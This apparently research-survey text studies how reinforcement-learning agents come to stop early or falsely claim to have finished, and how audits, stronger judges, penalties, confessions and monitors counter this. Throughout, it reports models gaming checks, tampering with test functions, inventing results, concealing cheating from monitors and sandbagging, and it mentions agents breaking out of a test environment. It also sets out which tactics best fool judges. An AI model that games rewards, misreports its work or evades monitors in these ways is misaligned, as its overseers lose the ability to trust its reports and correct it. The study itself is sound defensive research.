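Testing every part of every attempt takes a lot of resources, and a developer may not have to do it. A check that covers less than half of the work can still make finishing the whole task the agent's best policy if the agent cannot predict which part the check will cover.

### Tests the agent cannot predict

In the twelve-module task, an agent that knows which five modules the tests exercise earns 0.90 by stopping after those five and 0.76 by converting all twelve. Suppose the developer instead writes tests for every module and, after each attempt, runs the tests for five modules picked at random. An attempt that converts *n* modules passes only if all five are among them, which has probability

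$$\frac{\binom{n}{5}}{\binom{12}{5}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick five modules from the *n* converted ones, and the denominator counts the ways to pick five from all twelve.

| Modules converted | Chance of passing | Expected reward after step penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.8% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 7% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.12 |
| 11 | 58% | 0.36 |
| 12 | 100% | 0.76 |

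An attempt with eleven finished modules passes with probability 7/12, so finishing the last module adds about 0.42 to the expected reward, before a deduction of 0.02. Finishing all twelve is now the best policy, even though the verifier still tests only five modules per attempt.

An agent that already tends to stop at five may be slow to discover this, because converting a sixth or seventh module slightly lowers its expected reward, and it doesn't do better than at five until it reaches eight. Partial credit would remove the dip. If the reward is the share of the five hidden sets of tests that pass, each conversion adds 1/12 (about 0.083) on average, which is more than the 0.02 deducted for it. But a module with a deduction above 0.083 would no longer be worth converting.

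The selection of modules to test has to change as well as stay hidden. Training returns to the same tasks many times, and if the same five modules count every time, the updates will favour attempts that convert those five, even though the agent never sees a test. The same thing happens if certain kinds of module go untested across tasks. Suppose two of the twelve modules are never tested because nobody can write good tests for them. An agent that has learned to recognise such modules earns 0.80 by leaving them out and 0.76 by converting all twelve. This would produce the habit that Greenblatt described in Opus 4.5, which tended to skip work that was hard to check.

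### Random audits

Many tasks have no tests to draw from, but a developer can still send a random share of attempts to a stricter check, such as an inspection of the live system. Take the judge that accepts all finished work and 60% of unfinished work. Under that judge, a round of debugging added 0.04 to the expected reward and cost 0.05, so the agent did better by stopping. Now suppose 30% of attempts go to a check that accepts only 10% of unfinished work. The agent's false acceptance rate becomes

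$$f = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

The same round of debugging now adds 0.055, so the agent continues. Any audit share above 20% would be enough for this. If the stricter check costs ten times as much as the judge, auditing 30% of attempts multiplies the cost of checking by 3.7, while auditing all of them multiplies it by ten.

The margin is small, however. If the stricter check also rejects a fifth of finished work, *t* falls to 0.94 and *J* to 0.49. Debugging then adds only 0.049, so the agent again stops instead of debugging.

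Training can also shrink the margin by raising *f*. If the agent learns to write reports that fool the ordinary judge every time, *f* rises to 0.73 and the debugging adds 0.027. More than 56% of attempts would then need an audit, so an audit share that works at the start of training may be too low by the end. This all assumes that the agent cannot tell beforehand which attempts the developer will audit. If it can, it has a reason to finish only those.

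### Occasional use of a trusted check

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using the correct check occasionally mostly repaired plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it much more often. Plateaus were easier to repair because the faulty check no longer provided any training signal, so the model learned only from the steps that used the correct check. The researchers measured accuracy on single answers, so their results are not direct evidence about when an agent stops.

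Agents whose rewards include step penalties would probably be harder to protect this way. When every attempt in a group passes a weak check, even a small penalty strongly favours the shortest attempts, so training steps that use the weak check would counteract those that use the trusted one. A developer could avoid this by applying the step penalty only with the trusted check.

### Repaired tests and more accurate judges

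Better tests do not always produce a better model. Zhang's models trained on the larger set of extra MBPP tests were only 0.20 percentage points more accurate on held-out problems than those trained on the original tests. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs that the original tests accepted. Zhang measured only accuracy, not when the models stopped.

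A developer who wants to repair tests can start with the worst ones. Zhang's sample from before training is a good guide to which ones those are, because its false acceptances had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those during training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, and that an automated loop in Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

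Effects were larger in other training comparisons. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the best reward rose from 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

The mathematics verifier xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore only a rough guide to its value as a reward. These comparisons measured accuracy or reward and did not measure when models stopped.

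### Rubrics under weak and strong judges

A rubric divides a task into separate criteria, which should make it harder for a judge to overlook missing work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model considered met. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

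Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They showed the same answers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
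| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained under the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. The researchers ran each configuration only once, although two larger models trained under the weak medical judge showed the same rise in wrong credits.

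Many of these errors resemble accepting unfinished work. In about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

The strong judge could not make up for poor rubrics. When a three-judge panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

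In this case the model learned to write too much because the specification was incomplete. For an agent, the effect would depend on what the rubric omits. If a rubric for the twelve-module task names only five modules, even a perfect judge will give no credit for the other seven. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the quality and length of single answers, so their model never had to decide when to end a task.

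### Hardened judges and new exploits

Developers can also train a judge on the outputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe such an experiment with the pass/fail mathematics judge to which some models had learned to submit empty answers. Researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets.

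Most of the original false acceptances were empty answers, so the result is some evidence that a better judge can stop a model from giving up. However, the models were answering mathematics questions, not reporting on a long task. A similar experiment with agents could use failed attempts whose final messages falsely claim success, like the messages Advani created by rewriting admissions of failure.

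Hardening covers only the errors that someone has found. Another search found new strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A verifier can also become easier to exploit after training that improves its accuracy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned verifier performed well on a fixed set of mathematics answers. But after about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's assessment of the answers it was scoring, and the training later collapsed. The rewards from a rule-based checker and from a verifier without the fine-tuning stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment.

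In that experiment, GPT-4o scored 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint but never set the reward. A check held out this way shows the developer when to stop training or replace the check that does set the reward, but it doesn't change what the agent gains from finishing. Training also doesn't directly reward the agent for exploiting the held-out check's weaknesses.

A held-out judge can share weaknesses with the training judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained against judges that reason before scoring. These models learned to write answers that fooled both the training judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation.

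Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model answer with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without it. Under the weak judges, this gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising to the end. The timing matched in all four main runs, but the measure only detects a lack of progress and doesn't identify which credits are wrong.

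### Judges that inspect the result

A recorded attempt may not contain the evidence a judge needs, however capable the judge is. In *VeriCUA*, a judge model lists the conditions for success and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then operates the computer to investigate the unresolved conditions. The judge can use the probe at most twice. For example, if a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, the judge can direct the probe to look for a slide without notes, because finding one is enough to show that the condition is violated.

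The judge therefore also has to decide when to stop probing. If it gives a verdict without probing, training rewards it more for being right and penalizes it more for being wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time, compared with 68–70% for prompted judges ranging from the same small model to GPT-5.4. On the desktop tasks, the trained judge's agreement fell from 82.0% to 74.1% when it couldn't probe.

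Training with the better judge also produced a slightly better agent. A task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The agent solved 43.9% of 280 tasks before training, 45.7% after training with the prompted judge and 47.1% after training with the trained judge. The last two results differ by four tasks.

The trained judge used the probe on only 4.3% of the agent's attempts during this training, so most rewards still depended on the recorded actions and screenshots. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent stopped later or made fewer false claims.

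### Agents that supply their own proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent collect evidence that it completed the task. An agent that operates a phone ends its attempt by submitting a message and a short list of steps from its record. The software retrieves the actual actions and results for those steps, so the agent cannot alter them. If the record lacks good evidence, the agent can take further actions to produce it, such as opening a list to show that a new entry is there.

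The judge receives only the task, the message and this evidence, and must assume that anything not shown did not happen. In the twelve-module task, an agent with proof of only five conversions would fail. The rule is less effective at catching unwanted side effects. An agent that was asked to update Alice's address and also changed Bob's could pass by submitting a genuine screen showing Alice's new address.

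An agent receives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence proves that it failed, and another 0.8 if the evidence proves success. The agent therefore gets some reward for honestly documenting a failure, but it never receives less for claiming success with the same evidence. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such claims, the agent receives an average of 0.24 for a false claim and 0.20 for admitting failure.

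The models improved considerably on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, but much of the gain came from fine-tuning on example attempts before reinforcement learning began.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

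The agents took fewer turns as training went on, while their success rates rose or held steady. They seem to have become more efficient overall, though they could still have stopped too soon on some tasks. The researchers did not count false claims of success. They also did not run the same reinforcement learning with a judge that reads the whole attempt, so the benefit of requiring evidence is unclear. The Llama model eventually submitted only its last screen, which suggests that it had learned little about choosing evidence.

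### Scoring an attempt before it ends

Only one of these training studies measured early submission directly. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, cut each coding attempt off at 40 turns during training and had a judge score the unfinished work. The judge used a task-specific rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol had written by comparing earlier attempts with different test results. Most attempts had not reached a final message by turn 40, so the reward usually depended on how the agent was working rather than how it ended.

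Qwen 3.5 9B solved 51.6% of held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified after being trained this way, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts scored by tests and 44.5% before either kind of training. When the researchers let attempts run to the end, the rubric-trained agent's attempts got shorter during training, while the test-trained agent's got longer.

The shorter attempts did not come from more early submissions. The rubric-trained agent submitted within 40 turns in 27.1% of training attempts, compared with 32.7% for the test-trained agent, and the rubric-trained agent's rate did not increase during training. The researchers also searched the first 40 turns for claims of success by agents that had not run any program, and found them in 0.4–0.6% of attempts under every method.

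These measures would miss many premature declarations. They would not count an agent that runs one easy test and then claims success, or one that makes a false claim at turn 60. A submission within 40 turns may also be good. The comparison shows that shorter attempts need not mean earlier submission, but it changed the timing and the kind of reward together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger check.

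The study also found that a judge gave longer records higher scores. When it scored 500 attempts at intervals, its average score rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100, although the eventual outcomes were the same. This bias would matter if developers scored attempts of different lengths this way. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem in training by comparing attempts at the same cutoff.

### The price of a stricter check

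Stricter checks can leave a model with less to learn from, because more groups of attempts fail entirely. Yao and colleagues discarded groups in which every attempt had the same score, which removed 34.3% of groups when tests set the reward and 9.9% when rubrics did. Training with rubrics also used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the earlier attempts needed to write the rubrics.

Extra verification also takes time. Gupta and Joshi report that sending some mathematics answers to a model after a rule-based check improved results by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. A faster design, which consults a small model only when the rule-based check rejects an answer, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% longer. This design can only restore rewards that the first check wrongly withheld, so it would not catch an agent whose unfinished work had already passed.

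A check that wrongly rejects finished work can also teach odd behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues made a check reject every English answer, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. An agent whose finished work fails for lack of proof might focus on producing whatever evidence gets it past the judge. In their theoretical work, Lang and colleagues describe this as overjustification, in which an agent clutters a log to prove what it did. *SmartSnap* counters it with a small penalty on the amount of evidence, and its agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces per task.

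## What penalties for false completion and credit for admitted failure change

When every failed attempt earns zero, an agent that has failed loses nothing by claiming success. Developers can change this by deducting reward for rejected claims, giving some reward for truthful admissions of failure, or both.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose an accepted claim of success earns 1, a rejected claim costs λ and an admitted failure earns *b*. An agent that knows its work is unfinished can expect *f* − λ(1 − *f*) from claiming success and *b* from admitting failure. The false claim stops paying once

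$$\lambda > \frac{f-b}{1-f}$$

| False acceptance rate *f* | Penalty needed if *b* = 0 | If *b* = 0.2 | If *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | none |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 15 | 9 |

The required penalty rises steeply because a judge that accepts 95% of false claims penalizes only one in twenty. If *f* is 1, as it is when the tests skip seven of the twelve modules, no penalty is large enough. Catching more false claims lowers the required penalty. In the earlier example, auditing 30% of attempts reduced *f* from 0.6 to 0.45, which would cut the required penalty from 1.5 to 0.82.

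A penalty can also be too large. A check that sometimes rejects finished work will penalize some honest claims of success. If the penalty exceeds (*t* − *b*)/(1 − *t*), an agent does better by reporting failure even when it is sure that it succeeded. With *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.6 and *b* = 0, the penalty has to be between 1.5 and 4. There is a workable range whenever *t* exceeds *f*, but it narrows as *t* and *f* get closer.

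The penalty affects how long an agent works as well as what it reports. It widens the gap between acceptance and rejection from 1 to 1 + λ, so for an agent that will claim success either way, further work pays when

$$(q-p)(t-f)(1+\lambda) > c$$

Under the judge with *J* = 0.4, a round of debugging added 0.04 to the expected reward, less than the 0.05 deducted for the round. With λ = 1.5, it adds 0.10, so the agent should continue.

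### When normalisation cancels the penalty

Those calculations concern expected reward, but GRPO trains on advantages. If every attempt in a group claims completion, the penalty changes each reward *R* (1 if the check accepts the claim, 0 if it rejects it) to (1 + λ)*R* − λ. Subtracting the group's average removes the −λ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ. When two of eight claims pass, the advantages are about +1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the other six, for any λ.

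A third outcome prevents the cancellation. Suppose none of eight attempts finished the task. In five, the agent claims success, and the check accepts three of those claims. In the remaining three attempts, the agent admits failure and receives zero reward.

| Penalty λ | Each accepted false claim | Each rejected claim | Each admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1.5 | +1.03 | −1.55 | 0 |
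| 3 | +0.87 | −1.67 | +0.24 |

At λ = 1.5, the advantages of the five claims add up to zero, which matches the threshold for *f* = 0.6. At λ = 3, the update favours admissions over claims as a whole. But the three accepted false claims still have the largest advantages in the group, so training continues to reinforce whatever made them convincing.

Step costs also prevent full cancellation. A deduction of 0.02 per module matters less when the gap is 2.5 than when it is 1, so the penalty for false completion weakens the push towards short attempts. The penalty has no effect in groups where every attempt passes, which is where step costs have the most influence.

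Training cannot reinforce admissions of failure if the model never makes any. Li and Shi (2026) make the general point in *RLVP* that an extra reward or penalty helps only if attempts in the same group differ on it. They therefore start training with a few scripted demonstrations of the behaviour they want. Once some attempts admit failure, groups that previously provided no training signal become useful. For example, if all eight attempts in a group fail under a perfect check, and four claim success while four admit failure, a penalty of any size for false claims gives those claims an advantage of −1 and the admissions +1.

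### Credit that makes giving up worthwhile

Credit for admitted failure lowers the penalty needed, but it also pays agents for not trying. Converting all twelve modules costs 0.24 in step penalties. If an agent has probability *s* of succeeding and the check is perfect, working and then reporting truthfully earns *s* + (1 − *s*)*b* − 0.24, while giving up immediately earns *b*. Trying is worthwhile only if

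$$s(1-b) > 0.24$$

With no credit for admitting failure, the agent should try when its chance of success is above 24%. That threshold rises to 30% at *b* = 0.2, 48% at *b* = 0.5 and 80% at *b* = 0.7. At *b* = 0.76 or above, the agent should never try. To deter false claims with credit alone when the judge has *f* = 0.6, a developer would have to set *b* above 0.6, and agents would then abandon any version of the task they had less than a 60% chance of completing. Combining *b* = 0.2 with a penalty slightly above 1 deters the same false claims and discourages much less effort.

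Checking admissions of failure also helps. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an agent that can report a task as unsolvable and a developer who checks a share of these reports and gives no reward for those found false. If an unchecked report earns 0.95 and solving the twelve-module task earns a net 0.76, the developer must check at least 20% of reports to make working at least as rewarding as filing a false report. These checks catch only false claims that a task is unsolvable. An agent that stops after five modules and says so has told the truth, so a developer would want to reward that admission less than an accurate report of a real obstacle.

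These thresholds come from arithmetic, and the closest experimental evidence concerns penalties rather than credit for admitted failure. When Li and Shi trained agents with a penalty but no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids the penalty. With the outcome reward restored, a penalty on destructive commands reduced their number from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt on a command-line benchmark. Success was low both with the penalty (9.7%) and without it (12.2%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The penalized agents also issued about three times as many productive commands.

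Li and Shi advise penalizing specific, checkable actions and never a lack of progress. A false claim that the work is complete fits that rule when the developer can check whether the work was done. But an agent can avoid a penalty on explicit claims by leaving unfinished work out of its report, so the grader has to treat that omission as a claim that the work is complete.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

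Impossible tasks make false claims easy to catch, which should keep *f* close to zero. OpenAI used such tasks to train gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. Some were coding tasks that were impossible for reasons such as missing network access or the size of the task. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed content that the user's request depended on.

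| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests closely resemble the training tasks. Performance improved less on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, where recall rose from 0.44 to 0.53. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor of the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The two models differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training.

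A model that honestly reports obstacles may still misreport its work on tasks it could have finished. The later GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI may have trained differently, misled the user in 93.6% of the incomplete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues examined. Training models to report such work honestly would require long but feasible tasks and a reward for reports that match the log of what the agent opened.

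Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that letting models bail out of a task substantially reduced gaming, even without further training, but did not end it. They tested models on tasks where an unintended action scores well. In one coding task, a unit test expects a wrong output, and the model can either write code that passes the test or enter a command to submit nothing. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files is empty, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article after reading that the scoring code checked only the format. Bailing out earned no reward, so habits learned in training could still lead models to game the task.

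### A second report, scored only for honesty

When a single reward covers both the work and the report, a developer has to trade one against the other. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward them separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession listing the requirements the answer should have met, whether it met them, and any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can admit it and receive additional reward without losing the reward for its answer.

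In the twelve-module task, an agent could convert five modules, pass the tests, tell the user that the job is done, and then confess that seven modules remain. The developer would learn about the unfinished work, but the agent would have as much reason to stop at five as before. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so if the model had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

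The judge that scores confessions can also be fooled, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty can still be the easiest way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward on average in the main answer. In the confession, the model can show how it cheated, and honesty earns more on average than denial as long as the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time. The judge only has to confirm one fault that the model has pointed out, which is easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

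In one test, a weak judge scored responses to requests for text with a set number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write the required count, such as "(12)", after a sentence, regardless of its actual length. During training, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The model's confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

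A miscounted sentence is easy to point out, but other failures need a complicated explanation that the judge may misread. Suppose the judge would notice an undisclosed gap 1% of the time but misread a truthful explanation of it 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model gets a higher expected reward by not disclosing the gap. The penalty for an undisclosed gap would have to be more than five times as large for disclosure to be the better choice.

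Most failed confessions happened because the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. An agent that has lost track of which files it opened might fail to confess for the same reason. After Barak and colleagues trained the model further, it was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to miss an objective. But its results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), mainly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

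Researchers disagree about whether to train honest reporting into the same weights a model uses for its ordinary work. Confession training does this, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that it could in theory make the ordinary work worse. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model does the task. Barak and colleagues see shared weights as an advantage, because the model may then have better access to its own earlier reasoning when it confesses.

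### Scoring the decision to stop

A developer can also penalize an agent for stopping too soon, even if its answer is right. In Sin and colleagues' puzzles, when the red cylinder could still be under either of two cups, lifting another cup scored 0 and answering scored −7.42, whether or not the guess was correct. An unnecessary extra step reduced the reward only by a small time discount, so the reward mainly discouraged answering early.

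Premature answers became much rarer overall, but the change varied widely between benchmarks. The ranges below cover three models.

| Benchmark | Premature answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames (new games of the trained kinds) | 81–97% | 35–43% |
| RoboQuest (household robot tasks, not used in training) | 53–72% | 20–29% |
| Pro-Worlds (large images seen through a small window, not used in training) | 98–100% | 84–90% |

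Across the benchmarks, correct answers backed by enough evidence rose from 11–18% of episodes to 34–40%. Episodes in which the agent ran out of steps without answering rose by fewer percentage points, from about 1% to 9% for two of the models and from 9.6% to 10.6% for the third.

In these puzzles, teaching an agent to describe its progress accurately did not teach it when to stop. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for the accuracy of its stated belief, its success rate stayed the same on HiddenGames and fell on the other two benchmarks. The full method needs a simulator that can calculate exactly which answers are still consistent with the evidence. For the twelve-module task, a developer would need to know which modules remain unconverted, and could just as well use that information as the completion check.

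### Leaving cut-off attempts out

When training DeepSWE, Together AI left attempts that hit a limit out of the update. This treats them as though they had earned the group's average reward.

In the earlier example, a round of debugging with a 5% risk of a cut-off had a total expected loss of 0.096 and a gain of 0.04 under the judge with *f* = 0.6. If the group's average reward is 0.7, exclusion lowers the loss to 0.061. This removes most of the pressure from the limit, but the agent still does better by stopping because the weak check provides too little reward for continuing.

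When training excludes runs that hit the limit, those runs get no advantage, positive or negative. An admission of failure that earns nothing falls below the group's average reward and gets a negative advantage. Training therefore favours continuing until the limit over admitting failure, unless the credit for admitting it at least matches the average.

### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and it ended up doing so 79% of the time. They then repeated the training with a monitor that flagged tampering, and compared penalizing the flagged attempts with leaving them out of the update.

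With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced tampering to about 0%, while exclusion reduced it to 0.9%. When the monitors made mistakes, penalties still prevented tampering more reliably than exclusion, but they harmed the model's programming ability more, probably because they also punished innocent attempts.

In one failed run, the penalty was slightly too small to deter tampering. The monitor was 90% accurate, and the penalty equalled the 3 points for a correct solution. An attempt that tampered earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, or 0.8 on average. An honest failure earned 0.5. For a model that couldn't solve the problem, the penalty had to exceed about 3.3 to make honest failure the better choice.

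In the runs where tampering took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the model's responses grew much longer, and the monitor was worse at judging long responses. There were too few such runs to show that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but such evasion is the main worry about penalties.

### Fewer false claims, or better hidden ones

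A penalty applies only to the false claims that a check catches, so it can favour claims that are harder to catch. A diagram in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* shows that training against scheming, in which a model hides its misaligned aims, can either remove the scheming or teach the model to scheme better.

The same arithmetic applies to completion reports. Suppose an accepted claim earns a reward of 1, and a plain false claim fools the judge 60% of the time, while one backed by invented test results fools it 95% of the time. Without a penalty, inventing the results adds 0.35 to the expected reward. A penalty of 1.5 for each false claim caught reduces the plain claim's expected reward to zero but leaves the backed claim's at 0.875, so inventing the results now adds more than twice as much as before. Only a penalty above 19 would deter both. Hochberg derives this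 pattern for cheating in general, and in one example the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

In Hochberg's model, penalties lead to concealed cheating mainly on tasks that the agent doubts it can complete. When the agent is confident, honest work earns more reward than concealed cheating, so a penalty gets it to do the work. Training experiments give some support to the worry about concealment. In one that Hochberg cites, a model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

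Hochberg's own reanalysis of published training runs suggests the opposite. Other researchers had trained coding models with penalties from a probe, a classifier that checks a model's internal activations for signs of deception. Hochberg compared each model's pass rate on a visible test with its pass rate on all the tests. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 72% of runs without a penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty increased. Larger penalties were thus associated with fewer solutions that only looked correct. A good probe score was still weak evidence of good work, since 33 of the 67 runs that passed two versions of the probe check had gaps above 10 points.

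The objection's importance for false completion depends on what the check examines. If tests cover all twelve modules, an agent can disguise unfinished work only by tampering. If a judge reads the final report, one extra sentence may be enough to disguise it. Penalties are therefore safer when they are based on inspecting the result. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for cheating altogether, for example by repairing the tests, never favours concealment.

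Credit for admitting failure can also displace concealment, but its timing may matter. Hochberg simulated a single network and added the credit after cheating had spread. By the end of training, honest reports had not replaced concealed cheating in about half of the runs with one optimisation method and all runs with another. Rewarding honest reports from the start avoided this in nearly every run.

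According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The change followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, many of them working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, broke out of a test environment. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for attempts that its misalignment monitor flags, because penalizing them might teach models to hide misaligned behavior.

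Even a model that stops making false claims in training may have learned to avoid them only when it expects a check. OpenAI warns that such a model could misbehave after release wherever it believes that nobody is monitoring it. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with an independent one that plays no part in training or in choosing which model to release. If the training monitor flags fewer false reports while the independent monitor keeps finding them, the reports have become harder for the training monitor to catch. The independent monitor should rely on different evidence, such as the tool log instead of the agent's report, so that the same false report is less likely to get past both.
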